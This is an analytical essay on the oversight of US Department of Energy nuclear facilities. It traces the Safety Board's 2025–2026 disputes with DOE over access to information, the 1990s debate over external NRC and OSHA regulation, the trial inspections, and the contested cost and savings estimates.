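The Safety Board's July 2025 letter records that it had no refusals to report to Congress for the first half of 2025. In October its staff began to find requests unanswered. On 10 March 2026 two senior DOE officials, James McConnell and Greg Sosson, sent a memorandum telling the managers of DOE's field offices not to give the Board draft standards or other "deliberative" information. A manager who thought a request might be outside the Board's authority was to provide nothing and refer the matter to headquarters and the lawyers.

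McConnell and Sosson argued on legal grounds that the Board is "an advisory agency" with jurisdiction over defence nuclear facilities only, and that not every building on a DOE site is such a facility. They also argued that DOE had to protect the privacy of its internal deliberations. The AEC had made much the same argument about its advisers' letter on the Fermi reactor.

The Safety Board answered these points in an April 2026 letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. By law, the Board is entitled to the information it considers necessary, even if DOE disagrees. The Secretary may refuse access only to individuals who lack a security clearance or don't need the information for their jobs. The Board doesn't oversee the safety of weapon designs, but it has a right to any weapons information it needs for its own work. Congress changed the law in 2019 because DOE was withholding drafts on the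 same grounds.

The Board clearly has the better argument about drafts. DOE's argument about jurisdiction is stronger, because the law does limit the Board to certain facilities. But if DOE alone judges those limits, it also decides what its overseer may look at. On 30 April, the day after the Board's letter, Sosson explained in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) that Congress had created the Board because of growing concern about how well DOE was protecting the public and its workers.

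The Safety Board's July 2026 report to Congress lists eight explicit refusals in six months, along with many requests that DOE had simply left unanswered. It calls the problems with access "the most significant in its history". Several of them directly affected safety reviews:

- At the Pantex plant in Texas, workers use electrical testers on nuclear explosives, and a stray current could be very dangerous. The Board's staff were reviewing the testers when DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration paused its cooperation on 11 March to consider whether the Board had jurisdiction. The Board could not complete the review.
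- The same agency approved permanent exemptions from the safety basis rules for two projects at Pantex. It refused to show the Board the technical reviews behind its decision because they were "intended strictly for internal purposes".
- The Board asked for a memorandum about dropping the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", and for draft changes to DOE's rules on radiation protection. DOE provided neither.

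The Board had given DOE until 30 May to explain itself. The demand was legally binding, but DOE did not reply, and the Board could do little except tell Congress. The obvious next step would be a subpoena, but that must be signed by the chairperson or a member the chairperson has designated, and Lee signs her letters only as "Board Member". To enforce a subpoena, one part of the executive branch would have to take another to court.

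Some DOE officials have said that the department does not have to answer certain requests because the Board has no quorum. The Board replied that DOE's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. If the officials were right, a President could release DOE from oversight by leaving the seats empty. The law requires the President to nominate a replacement within 180 days or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee, but it sets no penalty for doing neither.

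By November 2026 the White House had still not nominated enough Board members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that month that the Board still lacked full access to DOE's site in Nevada. DOE is increasing weapons production while rewriting its safety rules. In August it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its directives and cancelled four others. DOE describes this as a shift from following procedures to holding contractors accountable for results, which could be an improvement if someone outside the department could check those results.

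Congress may rescue the Board again, as it did in 2019. So far, members of Congress have mostly written letters. On 20 November, members of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked DOE's own acting inspector general to investigate whether contractors had influenced the new directives and whether anyone had assessed the risks first.

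## What did the reformers of the 1990s propose, and what did their opponents answer?

In 1988 Congress chose an adviser over a regulator, but within five years DOE's own leaders were asking for a regulator. In 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's first energy secretary, announced that DOE would seek outside regulation of worker safety, which would naturally fall to OSHA. Stephens and Coleman, in *Toward External Regulation of the Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities*, report that she also raised the idea of oversight by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a House committee that year, along with the difficulties she foresaw. Tara O'Toole, who ran DOE's safety office, later explained the thinking in the NRC's *Briefing by DOE and NRC on Regulatory Oversight of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (1997), saying that the Cold War was over and that O'Leary had committed the department to "being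 regulated like everybody else".

### From a bill to a committee

In February 1994 the chairman of the House Committee on Resources and three colleagues introduced H.R. 3920, the Federal Nuclear Facilities Licensing and Regulation Act. Under the bill, DOE would have needed an NRC licence for every new weapons or research facility, and a presidential commission would have studied what to do about the existing ones. At a hearing in March, John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, said the NRC should regulate DOE's defence facilities. John Conway, the Safety Board's chairman, opposed this. Despite O'Leary's commitment, DOE asked for more time because many of its nuclear facilities were unique. The House never voted on the bill.

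In January 1995 O'Leary created an advisory committee as an alternative to the bill, and it went further than the bill had. According to the Department of Energy (1995), the committee had 25 members from government, Native American tribes, industry and the public, and it covered everything nuclear except the Navy's reactors. Ahearne chaired it with Gerard Scannell, a former head of OSHA. Both men had run agencies that stood to gain authority over DOE, and Ahearne had already given Congress his views. Joseph DiNunno, the Safety Board member who sat on the committee, complained of "a strong bias by the drafters" towards the NRC, though he found the final version better balanced.

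After eight two-day public meetings, the committee recommended outside regulation of essentially all aspects of safety at DOE's nuclear sites. Its main evidence was the widespread contamination and the immense cost of cleaning it up, which it said "provide clear evidence that self-regulation has failed" (quoted in GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, 1998). It also saw no reason to treat DOE differently from private industry and other federal agencies, which already had outside regulators.

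Another of its arguments, about DOE's structure, was that a regulator with no responsibility for DOE's missions that did not answer to DOE could give safety consistent attention. It would also enforce the rules more effectively, because safety would be its only job. An agreement between DOE and the NRC, which Moler (1998) sent to the Safety Board as acting energy secretary, summarises this argument.

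DiNunno thought the contamination argument was out of date. Most of the damage dated from before 1980, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the states had since taken over much of the regulation of DOE's pollution. In his dissent, he wrote that the committee had really considered whether there should be "MORE external regulation". He was right that old contamination is poor evidence about the DOE of 1995. But OSHA's evaluation was only five years old, and the environmental laws had not fixed the most serious problem it found, which was that the offices supervising the contractors also graded them on safety.

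Even DiNunno (1996), the committee's dissenter, accepted much of the diagnosis. *External Regulation of DOE Nuclear Safety* listed the few points on which the whole committee had agreed, including that DOE's history gave little reason to think it could credibly police itself without some outside force. The members also agreed that no outside authority could replace good safety management inside DOE, and that enlarging an existing agency was more practical than creating a new one.

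### Who would regulate what

The committee divided the work by type of danger. The NRC or a restructured Safety Board would regulate the safety of the nuclear facilities, and OSHA would protect the workers. But where OSHA's rules might interfere with the safety of the facility, for instance where an accidental chain reaction was possible, the nuclear regulator would handle both facility and worker safety.

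The Environmental Protection Agency's role would not change. States that already ran their own programmes under these federal regulators would have much the same role at DOE's sites as in private industry. DOE would keep the specialised job of preventing nuclear explosives from going off by accident and, at least at first, responsibility for security.

The committee also proposed changes to the law beyond this division of labour. The Atomic Energy Act allowed the NRC to minimise danger to life and property, and the committee wanted to require it to do so. It would also have let states set stricter safety standards for nuclear facilities, provided that these did not "unduly hinder" DOE's work. Citizens would have been able to sue DOE and its contractors to enforce the rules, a right they did not have against the owners of commercial reactors.

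The members could not decide between the NRC and the Safety Board. O'Toole, a member, called the result a "hung jury" but thought they had been arguing about the wrong question. In her view, the hard problems were finding rules flexible enough for DOE's wide range of work, making the change without overwhelming DOE or its regulator, and continuing to improve DOE's own safety management in the meantime. DiNunno preferred the Board because it was small, adaptable and already familiar with DOE's most dangerous work, but he added that reasonable people might disagree.

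### The working group's two options

O'Leary received the report on 19 January 1996 and gave the next stage to a working group under Thomas Grumbly, the department's acting under secretary. Its 22 members were all federal employees, most of them from DOE. Grumbly (1996) told the Safety Board that O'Leary wanted "a detailed plan to move the Department to external regulation". The group therefore assumed from the start that the move would happen. It considered four options and worked out the costs of two.

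| | Shared jurisdiction | NRC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Science and nuclear energy facilities | NRC regulates all of them | NRC regulates all of them within five years |
| Clean-up facilities | NRC regulates some; the Safety Board oversees the rest | NRC regulates some within five years and all within ten |
| Weapons facilities | NRC regulates some; the Safety Board oversees the rest | NRC regulates some within five years and all after ten |
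| Future of the Safety Board | Permanent, with a larger role | Merges into the NRC after ten years |
| Yearly cost of the outside bodies | $50–60 million | $150–200 million, reached gradually over ten years |

Most of the difference in cost probably comes from how much of DOE each option would have placed under external regulation. The cheaper option would have let DOE keep regulating itself at many weapons and clean-up facilities, with continued oversight from the Safety Board. The more expensive option would have ended self-regulation. The NRC had estimated that it would need 1,100 to 1,600 more staff to regulate all of DOE's nuclear facilities.

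O'Leary chose the more expensive option on 19 December 1996 and announced the next day that DOE would ask Congress for the necessary law. Her working group argued that outside regulation would improve safety, end the conflict of interest, match modern practice at home and abroad, and increase public trust. She left office the following month, before DOE had sent Congress a bill.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the idea in March 1997, but only if it got enough money and staff and a clear definition of its authority. The NRC later pointed out that the public would be no safer overall if work for DOE distracted the agency from civilian plants.

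### Delay and lawsuits at the weapons sites

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board made the fullest case against the plan. In 1997 Congress asked the Board what its role should be if legislators took up external regulation, and a year later the Board answered that defence facilities should have no regulator. The Board had an interest in the outcome, since O'Leary's plan would have abolished it, but its members also knew the weapons plants better than almost anyone else outside DOE.

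The opponents thought the most serious risk was delay. The United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so it needed new research facilities to check that its ageing weapons still worked. Under external regulation, a regulator might have had to license each one. The Board pointed to Louisiana Energy Services, a company whose application to build a uranium enrichment plant had failed after several years of hearings. In a 1997 lawsuit over the weapons programme, government lawyers had argued that even a modest delay "could have a serious impact in the short term". The Board added that an agency with the power to refuse a licence could overrule the President and Congress on a question of national security.

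The reformers had tried to allow for this. The committee agreed that regulation should not thwart or unduly impede the national security mission, and O'Leary's timetable left most weapons facilities until last, when the NRC would have had ten years' practice on the others. Congress could also have included a power to override the regulator. The Board's own report notes that the hazardous waste law lets the President override a regulator who gets in the way of a national security programme, and that no court can review the decision.

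Congress had even given an outside body a veto before. After the shutdown at Rocky Flats, it made an exception to the Safety Board's usual limits and required the Board to certify that plutonium operations could safely resume. By 1998 DOE had restarted operations in four buildings under this arrangement. For most of that time the weapons programme no longer depended on the plant, so delay mattered less than it would have at Los Alamos.

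These answers only partly meet the objection. A presidential override is useful when a regulator refuses a licence, but less so when a regulator is slow, because no President will want to intervene over every late review. The delay argument is a good reason for special rules at weapons facilities, but not for exempting the rest of DOE from external regulation. DiNunno estimated that only about 100 of DOE's 3,500 facilities were needed to support the weapons programme.

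Opponents of nuclear weapons might also cause delays on purpose. The Board cited a newspaper report that Peace Action, a disarmament group, was inviting hundreds of people to march on Los Alamos, and warned that such groups could use licensing hearings to cripple the weapons programme. DiNunno (2002) recalled in *Regulation of DOE Nuclear Facilities* that the committee member from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had proposed giving the public more rights to intervene than it had in civilian cases. Conway, Eggenberger and colleagues (1996) asked in their Senate testimony, *FY 1997 Defense Authorization Hearing*, who would decide when a state standard "unduly" hindered DOE, and said they expected lawyers to have a "field day" with the word.

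This was a fair criticism of the committee's drafting, but Congress could have adopted the division of labour without the citizen suits or the new powers for states. Keeping DOE self-regulating would not have stopped the activists from suing or protesting. The 1997 lawsuit relied on an environmental law that already applied to DOE, and protests did not depend on licensing hearings.

Hostile participants do not always do harm. The unions' challenge had not stopped work on the Fermi reactor, and opponents of nuclear plants had exposed the AEC's hidden doubts about emergency cooling. Lawsuits could also delay a clean-up or a research reactor, but the Board's argument that lawsuits would damage national security applied only to the weapons sites.

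### Fines, layers and cost

The Safety Board's other objections applied to the whole of DOE. The Board argued that if one federal agency fined another, public money would only move between accounts, and the agency that needed to fix something would have less to spend on it. In the Board's view, a fine would only draw attention to poor performance.

Fines are meant largely to draw attention, and in 1992 Congress had decided to let states fine DOE over hazardous waste. An outside regulator could also fine DOE's contractors instead, although the non-profit ones had little money of their own.

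The Board also disliked how many parties an inspector's finding would have to pass through. Conway and his colleagues described a site where an OSHA inspector who found a fault would tell a DOE official, who would tell the company managing the site, which would tell the company doing the work. They thought it simpler to train DOE's own staff to enforce OSHA's rules. But the chain is long only because DOE stays in the middle. NASA avoids the problem at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where the contractor deals with the regulators directly.

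Cost was a more serious difficulty. DOE's staff estimated that the move to the NRC would cost the department between $3.9 billion and $7.4 billion, on top of the NRC's own expenses. The lower figure assumed that one licence could cover many facilities at a site, and that contractors would become 40 per cent more productive over ten years, as the commercial nuclear industry had. The higher figure assumed a separate licence for each major facility and no productivity gain. This works out at roughly $270 million to $430 million a year over the first ten years.

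The Safety Board had spent less than $15 million a year on average since 1989, and it thought its oversight could achieve comparable safety benefits. This comparison understates the Board's relative cost, because its figure covers only defence facilities and leaves out what DOE spent carrying out its recommendations, while the billions on the other side are mostly DOE's own costs. A fairer comparison is between the Board's $15 million and the NRC's $150–200 million. The Board quoted a Senate committee's remark that its budget was about a tenth of 1 per cent of spending on defence nuclear work. By the same measure, the NRC would have cost about 1 per cent.

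The only large transfer to date suggested that the estimates combined the cost of moving to NRC regulation with the cost of meeting DOE's own existing standards. In the mid-1990s the NRC began regulating two uranium enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio, which DOE owned and leased to the United States Enrichment Corporation. Staff spent 192,000 hours rewriting 1,500 procedures to get the Kentucky plant its first certificate. DOE put the total for the two plants at $254 million, but attributed $128 million to meeting its own standards. The NRC put that share higher, estimating about $200 million for bringing the plants into line with existing DOE rules and about $40 million for the transfer itself.

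A large part of the apparent cost of outside regulation was therefore the cost of complying with rules DOE had already made. The same could be true of other old plants, though two plants are a small sample.

The reformers' claims about cost were no better supported. The committee said that DOE would save money because it would need fewer safety staff, but did not show how. Conway and his colleagues knew of no organisation that had cut its staff after coming under an additional regulator. DiNunno accepted that the committee had lacked the time and resources for a proper analysis, but he thought it should not have promised savings without one. The trial inspections that began in late 1997 were partly meant to replace these guesses with evidence.

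### Credibility and the improvement of DOE

O'Leary's supporters hoped above all to restore public trust. The Safety Board replied that DOE would earn trust by working safely rather than by getting another regulator in Washington. It gave DOE credit for creating boards of local citizens to advise its sites. DiNunno doubted that any regulator could fully reassure the neighbours of a nuclear plant.

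O'Toole answered that the public would not recognise good safety management "without external validation by an expert regulatory agency". Hers was the stronger argument, because safe work earns trust only if people can tell whether it is safe, and Fernald's neighbours could not. The Safety Board's own history also supports her, since the Senate committee that favoured an advisory board in 1987 had expected it to be "instrumental in restoring public confidence" in DOE. Both sides therefore accepted that an outside body should review DOE's safety, but they disagreed about whether that body also needed authority over DOE.

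Much of DiNunno's case was that outside regulation would solve "a problem of yesteryear". DOE had changed. At the Board's urging, it was making its contractors sign authorisation agreements, which set safety conditions for hazardous work much as a licence would. By November 1998 it had 40 of these, covering 77 defence facilities and activities. Contractors employing 60 per cent of the contract workforce had joined an OSHA scheme that encourages good practice, and OSHA had given two defence sites its highest rating. DiNunno feared that a change of regulator would interrupt this progress.

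An important difference between an authorisation agreement and a licence is that both parties to the agreement, DOE and its contractor, want the work to go ahead. The improvement also did not reach everywhere, as GAO's later survey of high-hazard facilities showed.

DiNunno conceded in 2002 that DOE's history gave sceptics reason to ask how long its new behaviour would last. He was cautiously optimistic, partly because the Safety Board was there to keep pressure on DOE. The argument against a regulator was weak on this point because it depended on a healthy Board and a cooperative DOE, and by 2026 neither condition held.

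### The science laboratories

DiNunno's most useful suggestion was to ask, for each part of DOE separately, what a new regulator would add. He thought the clean-up sites already had too many regulators with overlapping roles. This was partly true, but the hazardous waste law did not cover plutonium and uranium, which were among the most dangerous materials on the sites.

The reformers could most easily argue for outside regulation of the laboratories that did no weapons work, because delays there would not weaken the nuclear deterrent and disarmament groups had little reason to intervene. GAO later noted that Britain, France, Switzerland and Belgium all used outside regulators for comparable laboratories.

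One objection applied especially to laboratories. The NRC depended on them for research and technical advice about commercial reactors, and its chairman, Shirley Jackson, acknowledged that regulating them would create a conflict of interest of its own. The AEC's regulators had been in a similar position when they needed Milton Shaw's division to pay for their experiments.

DiNunno saw little to gain from the change. In February 1996, eleven months before Brookhaven announced its tritium leak, he wrote that he knew of no public pressure to change how DOE regulated its non-defence sites, and asked why anyone should bother. In 2002 he called a transfer of the ten science laboratories "more symbolic than substantive" because they held such a small share of DOE's nuclear facilities.

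## What did the trials of outside regulation find, and why was it dropped?

O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, chose to test outside regulation before deciding whether to ask Congress for it. In November 1997 he and Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, agreed that the NRC would simulate regulation at six to ten DOE facilities over two years. GAO saw this as a retreat, because O'Leary's working group had planned how to introduce outside regulation, whereas the simulations were meant to help decide whether Congress should allow it at all. DOE officials said the policy had not changed and that Peña's approach was "more business-like".

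### Three volunteers

DOE and the NRC completed only three of the planned trials. At each facility, NRC staff compared conditions with the rules they would apply to a private licensee, and at the first two they also worked through a mock licence application. The two agencies wanted to learn what the facilities would have to change, what switching to NRC regulation would cost, who should hold the licence and what the NRC's involvement would add.

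- **Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory**, in California, uses radioactive materials much as a large university does. The NRC thought one broad licence could cover the whole laboratory, and that regulating it would take about a fifth of one employee's time.
- **The Radiochemical Engineering Development Center**, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, produces elements heavier than uranium. Its staff handle highly radioactive material by remote control in shielded rooms.
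- **The Receiving Basin for Offsite Fuels**, at Savannah River, was a storage pool for used fuel, nearly all of it from research reactors.

DOE planned to empty the basin by about 2006, so it would probably never have come under outside regulation. Jackson had visited the basin and said she did not know why it was in the trial. Patricia Rathbun of the NRC's task force replied that DOE had proposed it and that there had been no other options, according to the transcript of NRC's *Briefing on Status of External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (1999).

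All three facilities had volunteered. Berkeley's officials volunteered because they felt very confident of passing. The Oak Ridge and Savannah River facilities had recently revised their safety analyses using a method close to the one the NRC planned to require. Carl Paperiello, who presented the results to the NRC's commissioners, said he could not rule out that this selection explained why the facilities looked safe. Commissioner Greta Dicus thought that many other DOE facilities were not as safe as the NRC would like, and that bringing them under its rules would be "very costly".

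None of the three trial facilities had a nuclear reactor, and DOE had excluded weapons facilities from the trials. Jackson defended the exclusion as consistent with O'Leary's timetable, which left the weapons sites until last. But GAO pointed out that people had called for outside regulation because of the reactors, the weapons plants and the heavily contaminated sites. The trials therefore tested outside regulation where it was easiest to carry out and had the least to add.

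### What the inspectors found

The NRC found that none of the three facilities needed prompt corrections or major refitting. It could have licensed Berkeley and the Oak Ridge centre immediately. The Savannah River basin would have needed some changes first, and its system for tracking nuclear material did not meet the NRC's requirements. In *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, Dicus (1999), the NRC's new chairman, told Congress that DOE's own requirements, "when adhered to", generally made a facility about as safe as the NRC's did.

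The trial at Oak Ridge also exposed a gap in the NRC's rules. Some of the heavy elements there can sustain a chain reaction, but the NRC had no rules for this danger because no company it licensed had ever held enough of them for it to matter. Its inspectors had to apply the rules for materials such as plutonium instead.

OSHA inspected for ordinary workplace hazards in separate trials. According to Jones, its inspectors recorded 75 violations at Oak Ridge. They classed 54 as serious, and two needed immediate correction. OSHA calculated that a private employer would have owed $75,000 in fines. It found fewer hazards at Berkeley, where the fines would have been $58,000. An earlier trial at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, in 1996, found no serious problems.

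OSHA said that it would expect results similar to Oak Ridge's at private sites of the same size. Complying with its findings would mostly have meant correcting hazards that someone had already identified. In 1990 OSHA had similarly found that DOE was better at discovering problems than at getting contractors to fix them. In February 1999 NRC staff assessed the Brookhaven reactor whose fuel pool had leaked tritium. They judged its safety programmes adequate but found several apparent breaches of the rules DOE and the laboratory had set for themselves.

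At the March 1999 briefing, Jackson asked what the NRC would add if DOE was already running these facilities safely. Paperiello suggested a well-defined process, openness and public confidence. Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield compared the situation to DOE's research on a waste repository in Nevada, where an adviser had praised the science but said DOE lacked the quality controls to back it up.

These are plausible benefits, but the trials could not have measured them. OSHA's fines were hypothetical and nobody had to obey the NRC, so the trials could not show whether real penalties would make contractors correct hazards sooner. A better experiment would have put a few laboratories under real regulation for several years and compared their accidents and uncorrected hazards with those at the other laboratories.

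### The argument over cost

DOE estimated that moving the three sites to NRC regulation would cost the department $7 million to $23 million, assuming that few facilities needed upgrading, and then $2 million to $4 million a year. The NRC put its own costs at about $2 million for the transition and less than $1 million for inspections. It also thought that DOE's estimate was much too high.

Most of the dispute at Savannah River was about paperwork. In March 1999 DOE estimated that bringing the fuel basin under the NRC would cost $6 million to $13 million, plus about $5 million a year after that. Both agencies agreed that the risk was low and that the people moving the fuel would keep the same equipment and procedures. DOE expected to spend the money on separating the basin's administration from the rest of the site and rewriting documents.

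In its cost estimates, DOE assumed that the NRC would apply every rule literally. For a centre at Oak Ridge, it included $4 million for alarms to detect an accidental chain reaction, although NRC officials had told DOE that they would probably waive this requirement because the centre operated safely and had thick shielding.

The largest disputed sum was $75 million at Berkeley, which DOE reported separately from its main estimate. The laboratory had two disused particle accelerators. DOE warned that the NRC might force it to decontaminate and dismantle them sooner than planned, losing the savings from doing the work slowly and recycling the materials. GAO rejected the figure for several reasons:

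- The laboratory had always intended to dismantle the accelerators, and $75 million was its estimate for the whole job. Outside regulation could have changed when DOE spent the money, but DOE would have spent it in any case.
- The estimate came from a 1992 report. Recycling had since cut the expected cost to about half, and laboratory staff had given DOE the newer figures before it published the old one.
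- The NRC had told DOE that it would probably waive any deadline, because the accelerators posed little risk to the public. DOE officials acknowledged this to GAO.

Paperiello also objected that the NRC had no legal authority over accelerators, so it could not have ordered anyone to dismantle them. This objection was weaker than it sounded, because the NRC would have wanted Congress to grant it that authority as part of any transfer.

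DOE also assumed it would keep all of its own inspectors. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan said NRC regulation on top of DOE's existing supervision would be "the worst of all worlds". He wanted DOE to step back and the NRC to license the University of California, which ran the Berkeley laboratory. At the time, the laboratory's radiation safety officer took direction from three parts of DOE, whereas under the NRC he would have answered to one regulator.

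DOE did have a good reason to be cautious. It had expected to spend $60 million on bringing the two uranium enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio under outside regulation, but by 2002 it put the total at $336 million. The work had taken four years and turned up 6,000 failures to comply. Much of the money went on meeting DOE's own standards, but DOE still had to pay for it. DOE also couldn't base a budget on a waiver from the NRC that an official had described only as "likely".

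The NRC could point to a more encouraging case. On the day of the March briefing, it issued DOE a licence to store debris from the damaged Three Mile Island reactor at a site in Idaho. In the trials, the two agencies had disagreed over who should hold a licence, whose environmental study would count and who would insure the work. They settled these questions in Idaho by having DOE hold the licence and insure itself, while the NRC adopted DOE's environmental study. DOE's manager there planned not to send his own safety inspectors to the building, since it made no sense for both agencies to inspect it.

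### DOE's decision about itself

DOE had a conflict of interest in these trials. It proposed the facilities, supplied the figures for its own costs and helped write the reports. Its leaders would then decide whether to ask Congress to take away some of their authority.

By May 1998 the NRC's task force, DOE and the laboratories had agreed on a report about Berkeley, including a section on the value that outside regulation would add. DOE did not release the report. Over the following months, as its management changed, DOE revised the report and removed most of that section. The NRC got one paragraph restored. Merrifield, who had followed the trials as a Senate aide and heard only encouraging accounts, said he was shocked that DOE's conclusions had changed so much without any real new information.

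Bill Richardson succeeded Peña in 1998. That September, DOE told GAO it would propose a law to bring in outside regulation at its single-purpose research laboratories. But on 19 February 1999, Richardson wrote to the Senate that DOE would propose no such law. He said many of the expected benefits "have not been demonstrated" and seemed smaller than the costs and difficulties. He mentioned unresolved questions about licensing and upgrading old buildings, and thought DOE could spend the money better on other work. He added in a second letter, to the House on 31 March, that DOE and the NRC could not agree on what the trials had shown. Neither letter took a specific position on OSHA regulation, whose costs were much less controversial.

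Richardson sent his first letter before DOE had finished the reports on the trials. Jackson asked Rathbun whether DOE had been revising them to support a conclusion the Secretary had already reached. Rathbun would not say that it had, and said DOE had given way on many points in the previous week. McGaffigan accused DOE of raising "red herring after red herring" to make the costs look high. In July the NRC sent Congress its own report, although the two agencies had agreed to write one together. The NRC concluded that its existing rules could handle most of the problems that had come up in the trials (findings announced in NRC 1999).

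The trials had not demonstrated a safety benefit, as Richardson said, but they could hardly have done so at three volunteer facilities that were already safe. DOE had also removed most of the section on the other benefits. Nothing in the record proves that anyone at DOE set out to mislead Congress, and the $75 million may have been a careless mistake. But the errors GAO found all made outside regulation look more expensive, and DOE had little reason to look for mistakes of that kind.

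Richardson promised instead to improve DOE's own oversight by holding managers accountable and setting up a safety council. McGaffigan said that this sounded costly too, and that it implied DOE was not yet good at accountability or correcting faults.

### The NRC's own conflict of interest

As Jackson had acknowledged, regulating DOE's laboratories would have given the NRC a conflict of interest of its own, because it relied on them for research and advice. It might have had to ask a laboratory for advice on a rule that the laboratory would have to follow, and it might have hesitated to penalise an organisation whose help it needed.

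In 1998 NRC staff identified 28 technical fields in which the laboratories' advice could create a conflict of interest. They advertised for other suppliers, and 72 companies and universities replied. Travers (1999), in *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories*, reported that the staff had found capable alternatives in 24 of the fields, but none in digital control systems, fire protection, radiation damage or the behaviour of nuclear fuel.

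Many of the alternatives had conflicts of interest too. In seven of the 24 fields, every capable supplier had a conflict, usually because it had worked for companies that the NRC regulated. All the firms that could advise on preventing accidental chain reactions had worked extensively at DOE's nuclear sites. Few people in the country understood these subjects, and most of them had worked for DOE or the nuclear industry.

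William Travers, who ran the NRC's staff, thought the existing procedures were adequate. Staff could examine each contract separately, use another supplier where one existed and grant a waiver where none did, though he admitted that they might need many more waivers than before. Needing a laboratory's advice might have made the NRC lenient. This is a serious drawback, but a smaller one than DOE's, because the NRC, unlike DOE, would not have been responsible for getting the laboratory's work finished.

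### Another plan

Before Richardson's decision, Congress had already told DOE to build its new non-defence nuclear facilities to NRC standards from 2000, and had authorised the NRC to license a plant that would turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. By 1999 the NRC had some role in more than twenty DOE projects. But each extension of its role covered a particular facility, and the laboratories remained under DOE regulation.

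In October 2001, House and Senate negotiators on DOE's budget ordered the department to plan how to move its ten science laboratories, but not its weapons and clean-up sites, to outside regulation. DOE was to assume that the NRC would take over nuclear safety and OSHA would take over worker safety, starting in fiscal year 2004.

DOE delivered its *Implementation Plan for External Regulation of Non-Defense Science Laboratories* (2002) a month after the deadline of 31 May 2002. The plan was surprisingly favourable to outside regulation, acknowledging that it might improve safety, public trust and efficiency, and that it "may well be the direction that the Department should take". The laboratories thought they could all move to OSHA regulation within two years. They thought eight of them could also get NRC licences in that time, but that Brookhaven would need up to three years and Oak Ridge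 up to four.

But DOE did not commit to going ahead. Five years after Peña had proposed a trial to find out whether outside regulation was worth having, DOE proposed another one. It would begin with detailed studies at two laboratories, followed by a cost-benefit analysis. If DOE then decided to continue, it would study the other eight.

Some of the problems DOE raised were real. It had stricter limits than OSHA on certain hazards, most importantly on radiation, so a change of regulator could have left some workers less well protected unless OSHA wrote new rules. OSHA estimated that revising its radiation rules would cost $6.4 million over five years. The laboratories also said they could not accept outside regulation if it meant losing the government's promise to cover their liability for a nuclear accident. DOE mentioned smaller problems too, such as old ladders whose rung spacing did not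 meet OSHA's standards, though it did not think the ladders were inherently unsafe.

Jones (2002), in *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories*, told a House subcommittee that DOE had been asked how to move to outside regulation but had instead reopened the question of whether to do so. The House Appropriations Committee called the plan "grossly inadequate" and said it could not rely on DOE for "accurate and objective information" on the subject. According to the committee, self-regulation did not make the laboratories measurably safer than outside regulation would, and it used up money that could have paid for research. The committee was probably right about the lack of evidence, but nobody had measured the safety benefit of outside regulation at these laboratories either.

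The companies and universities that ran the laboratories mostly agreed with the committee. GAO's *Observations on Using External Agencies to Regulate Nuclear and Worker Safety* (2002) reports that the directors of six of the ten laboratories, which together had nearly 90 per cent of the ten's budget, supported outside regulation on condition that they held the licences and DOE greatly reduced its own supervision. The directors of the five largest laboratories said that if DOE did so, they could cut or reassign up to 30 per cent of their safety and environmental staff.

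DOE's working group had noticed in 1996 that DOE's facilities had 22 such people for every 1,000 employees, while the private companies Monsanto and DuPont had 11 and 8, though both had once run plants for the AEC. DOE may have needed the extra staff if its work was more dangerous. Battelle could make a better comparison, because it ran or helped to run three of DOE's laboratories and also ran private laboratories under outside regulators. It said that it spent a third to a half less at the private laboratories, as a share of total costs, and that differences in the hazards could not account for the gap.

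GAO also visited Britain, where outside inspectors had taken over much of the oversight of two nuclear defence research sites within two years. The sites needed only minor upgrades, and officials said workers felt freer to raise concerns, though GAO did not verify what the officials told it. The government kept an internal regulator for its warheads. The British case involved defence work, which DOE had excluded from its own trials.

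### How much would outside regulation save?

Congress next asked GAO to work out the savings. GAO's *External Regulation Savings in Safety and Health Activities at DOE Science Laboratories* (2003) estimated that DOE had spent $145.3 million on safety and health at the ten laboratories in fiscal year 2002. DOE's own staff accounted for only $8.6 million of this, and the contractors spent the rest. Much of the contractors' work was answering DOE's requests for information, so the possible savings depended mainly on how many of those requests DOE would give up.

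GAO considered four arrangements. It took the estimates for the first three from a survey of safety managers at DOE and its contractors, and calculated the fourth itself. The last column below subtracts the $6.9 million a year that the NRC and OSHA together expected to need.

| Arrangement | Change in DOE's and contractors' yearly costs | Net effect after paying the NRC and OSHA |
|---|---|---|
| DOE holds the licences and keeps its current oversight | Up by $4.0–5.2 million | Costs $10.9–12.1 million |
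| Contractors hold the licences; DOE keeps its current oversight | Down by $0.6–0.9 million | Costs $6.0–6.3 million |
| Contractors hold the licences; DOE oversees them as a private company would | Down by $7.6–9.5 million | Saves $0.7–2.6 million |
| DOE copies NASA's approach at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Down by $41.2 million | Saves $34.3 million |

The House committee later quoted the $41 million as what DOE "could save", but it is the weakest number in the table. GAO started from a DOE study comparing NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory with Berkeley. After adjusting for differences in their work, the study found 7.69 safety and environmental staff per 1,000 employees at the NASA laboratory, about 28 per cent fewer than the 10.71 at Berkeley. GAO then assumed that contractors could cut these staff by 28 per cent at all ten DOE laboratories, and that DOE would keep only one safety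 official at each. But the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had no accelerator and little radioactive material, while Oak Ridge and Brookhaven had far more complicated hazards.

DOE complained that these estimates were not "decision-quality information", which was a fair criticism of the $41 million figure. GAO answered that the 28 per cent figure was slightly lower than the laboratory directors' own. It also conceded that the cut would vary between laboratories, and that contractors might reassign staff instead of saving the money.

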